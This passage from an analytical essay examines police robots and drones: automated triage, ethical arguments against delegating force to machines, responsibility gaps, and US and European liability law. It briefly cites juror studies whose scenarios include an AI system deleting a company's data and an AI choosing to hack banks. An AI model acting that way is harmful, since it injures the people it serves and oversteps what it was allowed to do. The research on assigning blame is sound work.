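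No patrol officer was needed on 4,629 drone missions, or about 18 per cent. Governing gives the example of a shopkeeper who complains about two people harassing customers. If they have left by the time the drone arrives, the operator phones the shopkeeper and closes the call. This saves officers' time and spares people an unnecessary encounter with armed police. But the department's headline figures don't include how many closed calls turned out to need an officer. Welfare checks are among the calls most likely to end this way, and a drone overhead can't see someone who has collapsed indoors.

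Other cities are following quickly. EFF reports that by February 2026 more than 1,000 American public safety agencies, including fire departments, had received the federal waivers they need for such programmes, though some have not yet started flying. The newer drones can launch from rooftop docks and fly to an address by themselves, so one operator can supervise several.

This automates the journey more than the choice of whom to help, but the two are hard to separate once launches are automatic. If three calls arrive and only one drone is ready, the software needs a rule for choosing among them, and even "first come, first served" sets a priority.

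### What carries over to a robot

In all these systems, a rank that is too low is hard to correct because it reduces the chance that anyone will discover the mistake. Officers who visit a woman with an extreme rating may soon notice if she is safe. But an officer who accepts a low rating can leave a woman unprotected without deciding to. She may wait three months for her next assessment, and the protocol requires police to report a reassessment to the judge only if her risk has gone up.

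A robot that ranks people on the spot could create the same problem within minutes. In the car park case, the man behind the van effectively gets the lowest rank because the software doesn't list him. The robot's one big advantage over VioGén is that it can look again every minute. But a casualty may die within minutes, whereas Hemid's family had weeks to ask for help.

Spain's rule that officers may only raise a score would not transfer well to triage by robots. The rule is a sensible safeguard when police can find extra help, but if there is only one medic, moving one casualty up the list moves another down. There is also much less evidence for setting a robot's scores. Spanish police have made more than eight million VioGén assessments and can check what happened afterwards, while no police force has comparable records of robots ranking people at a scene.

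Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher quoted by the Times, suggests that people should state their own decision before they see the software's, as the Durham officers did. This precaution would transfer better to police robots. If a commander had a few seconds to spare, she could mark which casualty she would treat first, before the robot's ranking appeared on her map.

The other is to check a random sample of low-ranked cases. If Chula Vista had sent an officer to a random one in twenty of the calls it closed from the air, it would have made about 230 visits since 2018, or roughly 30 a year. If none of those visits had found a person in need, the true share of wrongly closed calls would probably be below about 1.3 per cent.

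## Is it wrong in itself to let a machine decide to use force on a person?

Suppose police officers in a city wrongly use force on 100 harmless people a year, and a trial shows that robots would do so to only 40, without missing more dangerous people or treating any group worse. Some philosophers and lawyers think it would still be wrong to let the robots decide. For designers, the question is how to build a robot that may choose violence, or whether to rule violence out altogether. Asaro calls this the "deadly design problem".

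An action can be wrong in one respect and still be right overall, as when someone breaks a promise to save a life. Most of the arguments here show only that delegation is wrong in one respect, and having 60 fewer innocent victims might outweigh that. If the machines do make fewer errors, the strongest remaining objection is the power they would give to whoever controls them.

### Someone to appeal to

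Heyns and Asaro object that delegation violates human dignity. A simple version of the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person facing force is entitled to appeal to someone who can grasp what he stands to lose.
2. A machine cannot grasp this.
3. So letting a machine decide to use force on him violates his dignity.

The second premise is less obvious than it used to be, because a robot running a language model can respond to a plea. If a man shouts that his hand has cramped and he can't drop the knife, the robot may hold its fire. But it might do so without understanding what injury or death means to anyone, and nobody has settled whether AI systems understand this.

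The first premise is too strong. A police marksman may shoot a hostage-taker through a window without the man knowing the marksman is there. If that was the only way to save the hostage, few people would say that the police wronged him by not letting him plead. But the marksman did consider this particular man and his situation. A better premise would require a person to consider each case, whether or not the target can speak to that person. Full delegation violates this requirement, because whoever set the robot's threshold considered only people in general.

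Birnbacher (2016), in *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?*, doubts that appeals to dignity can support the case against autonomous weapons. He argues that people use the word too freely, and that the victim suffers the same injury whether a human or a machine selected the target. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, accepts that these weapons can offend dignity in several senses, but notes that other weapons do too. Sharkey advises critics to combine several objections instead of relying on dignity alone.

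Birnbacher's point about the victim isn't decisive. A guilty man convicted without a hearing still has a complaint, even if he serves the same sentence he would have after one. But decisions to use force often leave no time for anything like a hearing, and an officer with half a second to decide may give a man no more consideration than a machine would.

The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* adds that people can show mercy by choosing not to kill even when they are permitted to. Mercy matters more in war than in policing, because when police may lawfully shoot someone, another person's life is usually at stake, and sparing the attacker could get the victim killed. Officers have more room for mercy in minor cases. For example, an officer might decide not to wrestle an exhausted shoplifter to the ground. But officers may also be more merciful to people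 who resemble them.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, turn from the target to whoever makes the decision:

1. Whoever decides to use force on a person should do so for the right reasons, such as protecting someone.
2. A machine does not act for reasons.
3. So there is something wrong with force that a machine has chosen, even if a good officer would have used the same force.

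To support the first premise, they imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but who kills only enemies he may lawfully attack. Most people feel that something is wrong with this, although he breaks no rule. A police officer could have the same motive and also break no rules.

The example shows that the racist officer is a bad person, but not that it is wrong for him to fire. If a gunman is about to kill a hostage and the officer has the only clear shot, he should take it. The officer is also alarming because of what he might do when nobody is watching. A robot has no hidden hatred, although its software may have faults that appear only in unusual situations.

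A different reply to the second premise is that even if the robot doesn't act for reasons, the council that deployed it did, perhaps to protect people. Defenders of the argument can answer that the council had a reason for its policy but none for hurting this particular man. The lack of such a reason also troubles defenders of dignity, and it does seem to count morally against using the robot. But it is less clear why avoiding it should matter more than sparing 60 people a year from wrongful force.

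A robot could leave the hard cases to an officer. Sparrow objects in *Robots and Respect* that recognising a hard moral question takes as much judgement as answering one, so a machine that we can't trust to answer hard questions can't be trusted to refer them either. This overstates the difficulty. A student can often tell that an exam question is too hard for him, and a robot could call an officer whenever it detected a child or its image was blurred. But Sparrow is right that the worst mistakes may come in cases that look easy, such as when a detector identifies a torch as a gun with high confidence.

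### Respect and public opinion

Sparrow's own argument begins with the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war, people must treat those they attack as persons and not just as part of a situation. If a robot chooses the target, no human seems to be dealing with him at all. But Sparrow acknowledges that the robot's defenders could reply that it is only a tool, and that the person who launches it is the one attacking the target. Missile crews likewise fire at map coordinates without knowing who is there, and many people accept missiles as lawful weapons.

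Sparrow therefore relies on convention. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because people understand it as contempt for his humanity. The argument about robots has the same form:

1. Force must be compatible with respect for the target's humanity.
2. Shared social attitudes partly determine what counts as respect.
3. Most people see killing by an autonomous machine as deeply disrespectful.
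4. So such killing is wrong, even if a person launched the machine.

Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes the case weaker than critics of autonomous weapons might like. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, reply that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion. They also argue that using autonomous weapons to reduce casualties is consistent with respect. The first reply works less well for the police, who have no accepted equivalent of a long-range missile or a minefield. People expect an officer who uses force on them to know whom it is aimed at.

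The third premise is about public opinion, which pollsters can test. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* describes an early YouGov survey in which 55 per cent of 1,000 Americans opposed autonomous weapons, nearly 40 per cent of them strongly. In ARI's *AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026), 73 per cent of 2,200 Americans said that a human should definitely or probably have to approve a military AI system's use of lethal force, while about one in eight disagreed.

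Neither result shows that people consider the weapons disrespectful, since they might expect the machines to make mistakes. Their opposition may also be conditional. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39 per cent supported it, but opinions changed when respondents were told that another country was working on them. By contrast, few people would start to approve of mutilating corpses because a rival army did it. Experiments could separate moral objections from practical ones, but *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that most have used American participants and often "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval.

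Pollsters rarely ask about police robots that use force. GrowSF's *72% of Voters Back Police Drones and Cameras* (2026), a poll of 662 voters by a San Francisco advocacy group, found 72 per cent support for using drones and cameras after an emergency call, which is support for watching people rather than using force on them. Support for continuous camera monitoring of drug markets rose from 64 to 69 per cent when the question mentioned protections for civil liberties, so answers about police robots might depend on the safeguards a pollster describes too.

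One experiment is closer to the question, although its robot only gave advice. *Who guards the guards with AI-driven robots?* (Hohensinn, Willems and colleagues, 2024) reports how participants judged police who violently arrested an innocent passer-by. Participants were more willing to excuse the violence when the officers had followed an AI robot's advice. This counts against using public acceptance to test whether a practice respects people, because participants objected less to the same violence.

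Attitudes can also change quickly. Marcu, Lin and colleagues note in *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* that New York's police cancelled a contract for a robot dog after a public backlash, but the force has such robots again. The International Association of Chiefs of Police opposes arming drones partly because the public might not accept it. Enemark (2021) objects in *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing* that this reason would disappear if opinion changed, and Sparrow's argument has the same weakness.

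### Force that nobody can contest

These arguments mostly concern killing, although police use lesser force far more often. Blanchard says in *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict* that a debate focused on lethal harm overlooks other goods, such as freedom from domination. Domination here means being subject to coercion that one cannot contest. A tenant whose landlord could evict him on a whim is dominated even if the landlord never evicts him.

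Blanchard calls for more research on this and does not offer a finished proof. One version of the argument would be:

1. A state should not use force on people who have no effective way to contest it.
2. People have no effective way to contest force that a machine decides on.
3. So a state should not let machines decide to use force.

This argument applies to Tasers and pepper spray as much as to guns. Suppose a robot at a station stops a woman because she resembles a suspect, and blocks her way for twenty minutes. She isn't injured, but she can't explain herself to it, and the staff can't override it. In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, ICRAC, a group of experts who campaign against robotic weapons, describes how it similarly extended its objection to their use in war from killing to any force or violence. It acknowledged that it was declaring a principle, not proving one.

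The second premise depends on how a city uses the machine. The station could give the woman a button that connects her to an officer with the power to release her, and a court could later examine the robot's records. People often can't contest an officer's force effectively either. A man in handcuffs can argue and file a complaint, and neither may have any effect. So using a machine doesn't have to subject anyone to domination, but it would if the police force saved money by removing the staff who answer the button.

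A broader version of the argument concerns who holds power. A government that wants to crush a protest needs many people to carry out its orders, and some may refuse. Robots would reduce that need. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) argues that authoritarian governments would have strong incentives to buy autonomous weapons for use at home, because they would be a cheap and reliable way to stay in power.

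Greater accuracy doesn't answer this objection and may strengthen it, because a robot that rarely mistakes one face for another is more useful to a government that wants to arrest its critics. Courts and elections can limit the danger in a democracy, but the robots will still be there if those limits fail. The objection concerns large numbers of robots and who commands them. It is much weaker against a single robot that police use in hostage sieges, because that robot would hardly change how much a government depends on its officers.

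### What distance changes

Some objections to robots would remain even if a person made every decision. Enemark asks whether officers could ethically use armed drones under remote control, where a human can weigh the reasons and hear an appeal.

The main argument for them is that protecting officers can also protect the public. Enemark cites Northern Ireland, where police used much less force after receiving body-length shields and fireproof overalls. The example is encouraging, but those officers still faced people in person, unlike a drone operator.

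On the other hand, an operator has fewer ways to be gentle. When officers use force, they most often use their bodies, by pushing with an open hand or holding someone's arm. A drone's mildest options are weapons that work at a distance, such as Tasers and sprays, so it may use too much force because it can't use less. An operator also cannot feel how hard the drone is hurting someone. A future robot with hands that can apply gentle force might remove part of this difficulty, but today's armed drones have no such hands.

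The balance depends on the situation. Enemark thinks a drone could justifiably stop a lone sniper firing from a tall building with no bystanders nearby. An officer on the scene would be better able to deal with a hostage-taker, because the officer can negotiate and immediately accept a surrender. Using machines against crowds is a particular concern because protesters may become angrier when they can't see or reach the operators.

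There is a little evidence on how distance affects operators. *‘Drones for good’*, a study of the Dutch police drone team, reports that officers felt distant from "real" operations and from their profession's core values, to serve and protect, but remained strongly committed to those values. Their drones were for observation, so the study can't show how they would have behaved with weapons.

Delegating the decision to a machine would not solve any of these problems. An autonomous drone would have the same limited tools, and no one would be watching who might feel uneasy about using them.

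### Would refusing safer robots cost lives?

In the imagined city, a ban on delegation means that police wrongly use force on 60 more harmless people each year. One of them might ask why a frightened officer should have broken her arm to spare people the indignity of having a machine decide. Her complaint is also about respect. An officer who mistakes her phone for a gun because he fears her race insults her in a way that a machine need not.

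MacIntosh (2014) takes this thought much further in *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law*, defending the automation of weapons, and even of making and enforcing law, partly because designers can build machines without human biases. Designers can try to do this, but software may repeat one bias in thousands of encounters. The case for machines also relies on comparing them with people as they are. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, published an essay questioning how common the human qualities that critics want to preserve are.

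One of Sparrow's answers to the claim that fewer deaths justify autonomous weapons is that a better record than someone else's is no excuse. Soldiers who negligently kill two civilians for every ten enemies can't defend themselves by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. This is a good reply on behalf of a particular victim, who has a right not to be hurt, but it doesn't help a council decide what to do when every option will hurt somebody.

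The other answer is about consent, since residents might say they prefer robots to frightened officers. But Sparrow compares offering them this choice to telling people you will threaten them with soldiers unless they accept machines. The council could give residents a better choice by training its officers or sending fewer armed ones. That would take time, though, and a resident who prefers the robot in the meantime has a reason to, even if the choice is unfair.

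The most practical reply is that police can get much of the benefit without delegation. Suppose remote-controlled robots, with officers making the decisions, would wrongly hurt 45 people a year. Delegation would then spare only five more people, rather than 60. The council should weigh those five people against the moral objections to delegation and the new power it would give the police. If operators were much worse than the software and wrongly hurt 80 people a year, delegation would spare 40, and the case for it would be much stronger.

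### Should roboticists work with the police at all?

Some critics think that the police shouldn't have robots whoever makes the decisions. Williams and Haring, in *No Justice, No Robots*, want roboticists to refuse all collaboration with American police. Their argument is about trust:

1. Roboticists should collaborate only with partners they have good reason to trust.
2. The origins, incentives and conduct of American policing give them no such reason.
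3. So they should not collaborate with American police.

Williams and Haring imagine a roboticist, Rita, who is considering working with a police lieutenant to build a bomb-disposal robot. The lieutenant may be honest, but someone else in his force might misuse the robot, or another force might acquire it. They mention police in Maine who used a robot to bomb a mentally ill resident's home in 2018. Even if nobody misuses the robot, Rita's work could improve the reputation of an institution that doesn't deserve it. It could also make students from groups the police have mistreated less willing to join her laboratory.

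Some of Williams and Haring's evidence concerns human police rather than robots. They cite José Guerena, a veteran whom officers shot 22 times during a drug raid in 2011, but that case is better evidence about raids. They also judge the institution as a whole, so a force with an excellent record would still get no help. Someone who thinks the police can be reformed will reject the second premise. Williams and Haring allow that sweeping reform could change their conclusion, though they consider abolition more likely to be necessary.

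Refusal could also endanger officers if they have to approach bombs or armed people themselves. It is unclear how much refusal would achieve. Williams and Haring argue that police need roboticists' help because robots are specialised machines. But the American military had already passed about 700 robots to police by 2016, so a boycott by university researchers might slow the supply without stopping it.

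### Do the arguments apply to triage?

Most of these arguments are weaker when a robot decides whom to help. Using force means deliberately harming someone, while triage divides up help when there isn't enough for everyone. A woman who survives because a robot sent a medic to her has little reason to complain that it didn't care about her. Convention is also less of an obstacle, since hospitals already use scores to rank patients waiting for organs.

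In triage, dignity matters more for the people ranked last. If a robot labels a man as beyond help, he may lose his last chance of survival, and his family could reasonably want a person to have looked at him first. Williams and Haring's objection would apply if police ran the triage robots, but a city could have its ambulance service run them instead.

The domination argument applies mainly to slower kinds of ranking. A bleeding casualty needs a tourniquet more than a chance to challenge the robot's decision. But a Spanish woman may have to live with a low VioGén rating for months. Police must now tell her the rating, so she can contest it if an officer will listen and has the power to change it.

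## Who answers for it when a robot harms the wrong person?

When an officer steers a robot and decides to use force, liability is the same as if she had used the force in person, as Scherer argued in *On Robot-delivered Bombs* (2016) after the Dallas killing. Responsibility is harder to assign when software makes some of the judgements. Somebody usually still deserves blame, often the people who bought the robot and chose its settings. But an American victim may be unable to make any of them pay, and the officer nearest the machine may take the blame for other people's decisions.

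### Can a machine leave nobody to blame?

The term "responsibility gap" dates from 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines break the usual link between control and blame:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. A manual tells the operator what a machine will do, so responsibility normally passes from the manufacturer to the operator.
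3. A machine that goes on learning after its sale may do things that neither of them could predict.
4. So neither of them is responsible for those things.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor. Its software worked as designed, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, considers an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers could not control what the aircraft would choose, and may have warned the buyers of this. The commander sent the aircraft but did not pick the target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because fighting justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

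In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies that armies already divide responsibility among many people through the chain of command, and can do the same for robots. Police forces have a chain of command too. Military law also holds commanders responsible for some crimes by their subordinates, but Oimann points out in *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps* that this doctrine originally concerned human subordinates.

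Matthias's third step proves less than it seems to. A council that sets a Taser's threshold at 80 per cent can predict that the robot will hit some harmless people, even though it can't predict that the robot will hit a particular man holding a torch. The council is responsible for choosing that risk. Similarly, a police dog handler can't foresee every bite but still answers for letting go of the lead.

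A gap in responsibility remains when everyone took proper care and the robot still made a rare mistake. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare such cases to the failure of a bridge. If the engineers built it to a reasonable standard and the users kept to the weight limit, nobody may be to blame. That seems right, but the victim still has medical bills, and a city can pay those even if nobody is at fault.

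### The nearest human

In practice, one person may get too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the core, and newspapers blamed human error. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about a pipe that kept clogging.

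In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The officer in the supervised car park case could easily become a crumple zone. The police report might show only her approval, not the cropped picture or the ten-second countdown. However, some operators do deserve blame. If she had the full video open beside her and never looked at it, she would share the blame.

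### What counts as control?

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a definition of meaningful human control that explains why her button isn't enough. It has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people, so that if those reasons were different, it would act differently.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for it.

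One example of a failure of tracking is software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. A gun detector that reacts to the way someone holds a torch has a similar fault, because it isn't responding to the reason for using force, which is that somebody is in danger.

Tracing responsibility to a person can fail even when everyone is conscientious, because there may be nobody who both knows the robot's limits and feels responsible for how it is used. The programmers may know that the detector is unreliable at dusk but assume that the police will decide when to use it, while the police may accept that the decision is theirs but overestimate the detector.

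Under this definition, an officer who presses "approve" may not be in control of the robot. A robot can also be under control when nobody is watching it, and one that can only block a doorway, in a building where engineers have tested it, might qualify. A robot that does exactly what a malicious officer wants also meets the conditions, so they don't guarantee good behaviour. They also leave open whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to those reasons. They are therefore more useful for assigning duties before a robot goes into service than for deciding who is liable after it harms someone.

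### Suing the operator

Suppose the man with the torch breaks an arm when the Taser makes him fall, and sues in an American court. He would probably sue the officer who pressed "approve" first. Section 1983, a federal law from 1871, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. He would have to show that she seized him and that the force was unreasonable.

The seizure is easy to show here because she meant the Taser to stop him, even though she was wrong about the gun. A seizure would be harder to show if the robot had aimed at an armed man and hit someone beside him. Lexipol, a company that writes policies for police forces, describes a 2026 case in which a less-lethal round broke a woman's finger during unrest in Des Moines. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, held that force is a seizure only if it shows an intent to restrain,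 which excludes accidental force, and her claim failed. In an opinion on FindLaw, the same court found that a deputy had not seized a woman when a fragment of his bullet touched her.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, takes a different view. A Cleveland officer firing at a suspect accidentally shot a colleague, Jennifer Kilnapp. Judge Moore (2026) wrote for the court that an officer who fires intentionally, in circumstances that show an intent to restrain, seizes anyone the bullet hits. A bystander's rights may therefore depend on which state the robot is in.

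If a fault made the robot fire before anyone pressed a button, the shooting would probably not be a seizure under the Fourth Amendment. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the Supreme Court gave the example of a parked police car that slips its brake and pins a passer-by against a wall. That may be a tort, a wrong that the victim can sue over under state law, but it does not violate the Fourth Amendment.

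*Brower* also suggests that police could not escape liability by delegating the decision completely. Officers parked a lorry across a road, and a fleeing driver crashed into it and died. The court treated this as a seizure because the lorry stopped him as the officers intended, even though nobody was controlling it. A robot that police send out to stop armed people is closer to that roadblock than to a parked car that rolls away by accident.

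Proving that the force was unreasonable is harder. Under *Graham*, a reasonable mistake about a gun can excuse an officer. Her lawyer would argue that any reasonable officer would trust an 84 per cent match from equipment the department had approved. The man's lawyer would answer that she was safe in a control room and that the full video showed him helping a casualty.

Even if he wins that argument, she can claim qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a "clearly established" right. Isaacs and colleagues show how narrowly courts can read that phrase. An earlier court had ruled that police may not release a dog on a suspect who is lying down, but a later court decided that this did not clearly establish a rule against releasing one on a man sitting with his arms raised. Each new sensor or feature on a robot could give police another way to distinguish their case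 from earlier ones. Police1 reports that Kilnapp also lost to this defence, even though the court agreed that her colleague had seized her.

The man's chances would be better on the West Coast. According to the law firm Best Best & Krieger, the Ninth Circuit found that police in Washington state used excessive force when a sergeant fired a Taser at a neighbour who had taken two steps back and stopped. But the officer in the control room could reply that, in that case, no software had labelled the neighbour as armed.

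### Suing the city

A city can't claim qualified immunity, and it usually pays the damages its officers owe. But under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), it is not liable just because it employs someone who violated the Constitution. The person harmed must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation.

Robots might make a city's policy easier to prove. An officer's tendency to shoot too soon is seldom written down, whereas a robot's decision threshold is a number that somebody chose. If the city approved a threshold of 80 per cent, or told operators to decide within ten seconds, the man who was harmed can point to that as a policy.

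However, if the policy itself is constitutional, he usually has to prove that the city was deliberately indifferent to an obvious risk. Courts often look for a pattern of similar violations, and the first person a new robot hurts won't have one. A *Monell* claim also generally fails if there was no violation. Midpage summarises a case in which officers aiming at a driver shot his passenger. The court found that they had not seized the passenger and rejected the *Monell* claim too.

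### Suing the vendor or a private operator

Isaacs and colleagues expect immunity to lead victims to sue the companies that make robots. The man could argue that the design was defective because a reasonable alternative would have been safer, such as one that locked the Taser until the operator had looked at the whole scene. He might also benefit from a proposal they discuss for self-driving cars, under which a court would infer from the accident itself that the software was faulty. The company could use the robot's data to rebut this.

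The vendor might reply that it had warned the police about poor light, that the city chose the threshold, or that the officer's approval was the real cause of the injury. It could also point out that a Taser is supposed to hurt people. The man would answer that the defect was in how the system selected him.

Isaacs and colleagues suggest dividing liability according to what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Example | Who should be liable |
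|---|---|---|
| Police used a working robot for a bad purpose | An officer uses it to hurt a suspect out of malice | The police, and perhaps the vendor if it should have added a lock |
| The robot malfunctioned during a proper task | A patrol robot runs into a bystander | Usually the vendor |
| The robot achieved a proper goal in an unexpected and harmful way | It catches a robber but injures bystanders | Perhaps both |

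The torch case doesn't fit any row exactly, because the software made a mistake and a person then approved it. It is closest to the last row, and splitting the cost seems fair. In driving, more automation tends to move liability from the driver to the manufacturer. Isaacs and colleagues think that more automation in policing should perhaps increase the liability of the police, who would otherwise have less reason to supervise their robots.

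Section 1983 may not cover a pilot who works for a private company in another state, like those who fly the school drones. It covers private people only when they act on behalf of a state or local government, so it might apply to a company under contract to the police but probably not to one guarding a shop. If it does apply, the pilot may have less protection than an officer. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court refused qualified immunity to guards at a privately run prison.

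The victim can also sue the pilot and the company for battery or negligence under state law, without having to prove a constitutional violation. Courts in the place where the injury happened can usually hear the case, even if the pilot and company are far away. A small company may be unable to pay, so a city or school should check the company's insurance before hiring it.

Because some victims would still get nothing, Isaacs and colleagues propose a fund like the American one for people injured by vaccines. Vendors and police forces would pay a tax on each robot, which regulators would set according to the robot's safeguards and past claims. Victims could claim from the fund without overcoming qualified immunity. This would help the man with his medical bills, but a wealthy police force might pay the tax instead of taking more care. The Policing Project suggests that a task force could propose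 removing immunity when reckless or negligent conduct leads to injuries from robots equipped to use force.

### Suing in Europe

European victims don't face qualified immunity in this form. At the European Court of Human Rights the defendant is the state, not the officer, and the Convention also requires countries to provide an effective remedy at home. In Germany, for example, the state generally pays in the official's place. Adensamer and Klausner want the debate about police automation to focus on the right to an effective remedy, the responsibility of organisations, and the rights of employees who have to work with the software. Holding the organisation responsible is also a good way to keep the operator from taking the blame for the system's failures.

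Claims against manufacturers should become easier too. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, note that the directive applies strict liability to AI products released from that date, so a victim need not prove negligence. It expressly treats software as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

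The man with the torch could still claim only if the robot was defective, and the new rules won't cover robots already on the market when they take effect. The rules also concern manufacturers, so they don't help someone hurt because police misused a robot that had no defect. The woman a robot held at a station for twenty minutes would probably get nothing either, because the rules compensate harm such as injury and property damage, not loss of liberty.

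### What investigators would need

All these claims depend on finding out what the software did and what the officer saw. Matthias explains that nobody can look up what a neural network has learned, as one could with a list of written rules. Investigators can only give it inputs and observe its outputs, so they need the original inputs and the same network. In the car park case, they would need:

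- **Logs** of every detection, recommendation and command, with times and the threshold in force.
- **Recorded inputs** from all the cameras and microphones, along with the operator's screen, because the cropped picture left out most of the scene.
- **A frozen copy of the model** and its settings, so that they can rerun the decision and see whether better light or a wider picture would have changed it.
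- **Independent access** to all of this, for people who work for neither the police nor the vendor.
- **The name of the officer who authorised the force**, and the names of those who approved the settings.

The frozen copy of the model is the easiest evidence to lose, because a routine update can replace that version before anyone complains. If the robot learns on duty, its model may change even sooner. Some models give different answers to the same input, so investigators may have to run the case hundreds of times and report how often the model misclassifies the torch as a handgun.

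Vendors may resist independent access. The Marshall Project (2022) reports that companies fiercely guard the details of police robots, and that Boston Dynamics had sued a rival maker of robot dogs over its patents. Courts can let experts examine the software in confidence. A city has more leverage before it signs the contract, when it can make access a condition of purchase.

Recording everything also intrudes on privacy, because a drone films many people who have nothing to do with the call. Isaacs and colleagues suggest recording whole deployments but deleting the video after a fixed period unless it relates to an investigation. They would also require police to publish certain videos, such as those showing the use of force.

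### Whom do people blame?

Juries decide many American lawsuits, so ordinary people's ideas about blame can affect who pays. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in accidents involving generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam or an AI system deleting a company's data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

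The researchers then explained that an AI system can't be legally at fault, and asked the participants to divide the fault again. One participant had first assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The participant changed this to 25 for the victim, 30 for the company and 45 for the user, so the company's share fell even though it had deployed the AI.

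In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Some participants had scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. After allowing for that, the victim or user still got extra blame in 26 of 95 verdicts.

This could leave victims without compensation. In a few American states, a person who is even slightly at fault for an accident can't recover any damages for negligence, and many others bar anyone who is at least half at fault. A juror who could no longer blame the robot might decide that the man should have dropped his torch. However, none of the four accidents involved a police robot, and jurors may react differently to one.

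Other experiments suggest that blame depends on how people describe the machine. *Who is responsible?* (2025) cites a study in which participants blamed a robot almost as much as the human when researchers described it as autonomous, but about as much as the surroundings when they described it as non-autonomous. A police force might therefore deflect criticism by calling its robot autonomous, even if officers had made the important choices.

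*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) tested a situation closer to full delegation. Either a human or an AI set the goal of making money, and the other decided to do it by hacking banks. Participants put more blame on whichever did the hacking. By the same reasoning, they might blame the robot more than a duty officer who only told it to make the car park safe.

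These results don't show that the nearest human always takes the blame, as Elish's cases might suggest. Nguyen and colleagues cite one driving study in which people blamed the automated driver less when both it and the human had made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. Police officers may also get more sympathy than nuclear plant operators, especially if a robot advised them, as in Hohensinn and colleagues' experiment.

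### When the robot misses a casualty

The older man behind the van would have a much weaker case in an American court. The robot never touched him, so there was no seizure. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not generally require officials to protect people from private harm. People in custody are an exception, and many courts recognise another for dangers that officials created. If the robot had injured him during an arrest, the police would have had to get him medical care.

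He could sue for negligence under state law, but many states hold that police owe their duty to the public as a whole, not to a particular person in need. He or his family would also have to show that help would have come in time, which is difficult if the only medic was busy stopping the woman's bleeding. A claim against the vendor has the same difficulty, although he could argue that a reasonable design would have made the drone circle the van.

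Moral responsibility depends on how the designers balanced missed detections against false alarms. Matthias discusses a program that looks for lung cancer cells under a microscope. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely, and Matthias thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmer for the false alarms. Designers who let a triage robot ignore faint signs of a body, to keep false alarms off the medics' map, would deserve more blame.

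European law is more favourable to him, because states must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life. The 2020 judgment against Spain's Interior Ministry over a low VioGén rating shows that a state can be liable for failing to protect someone. A robot's recordings could help prove what the police ought to have known. If one frame shows the man's feet beside the van, the police had the information and did not use it. But a system that saved only the seconds around each use of force would have deleted that frame, because overlooking someone does not trigger a save.

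## What do national and local rules now allow?

In most of the United States, no law about robots prohibits police from arming a ground robot, though any force they use with it must still be lawful. Federal law does forbid armed drones unless the aviation regulator gives permission. Hardly any American rules address whether a person or a machine decides to use force. European law restricts some decisions by machines but mostly leaves each country to decide whether robots can carry weapons.

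### Armed drones under federal law

The main American rule is section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) quotes in a notice to its staff. It bars anyone from operating a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" unless the head of the FAA authorises it. The quoted sentence contains no exception for police.

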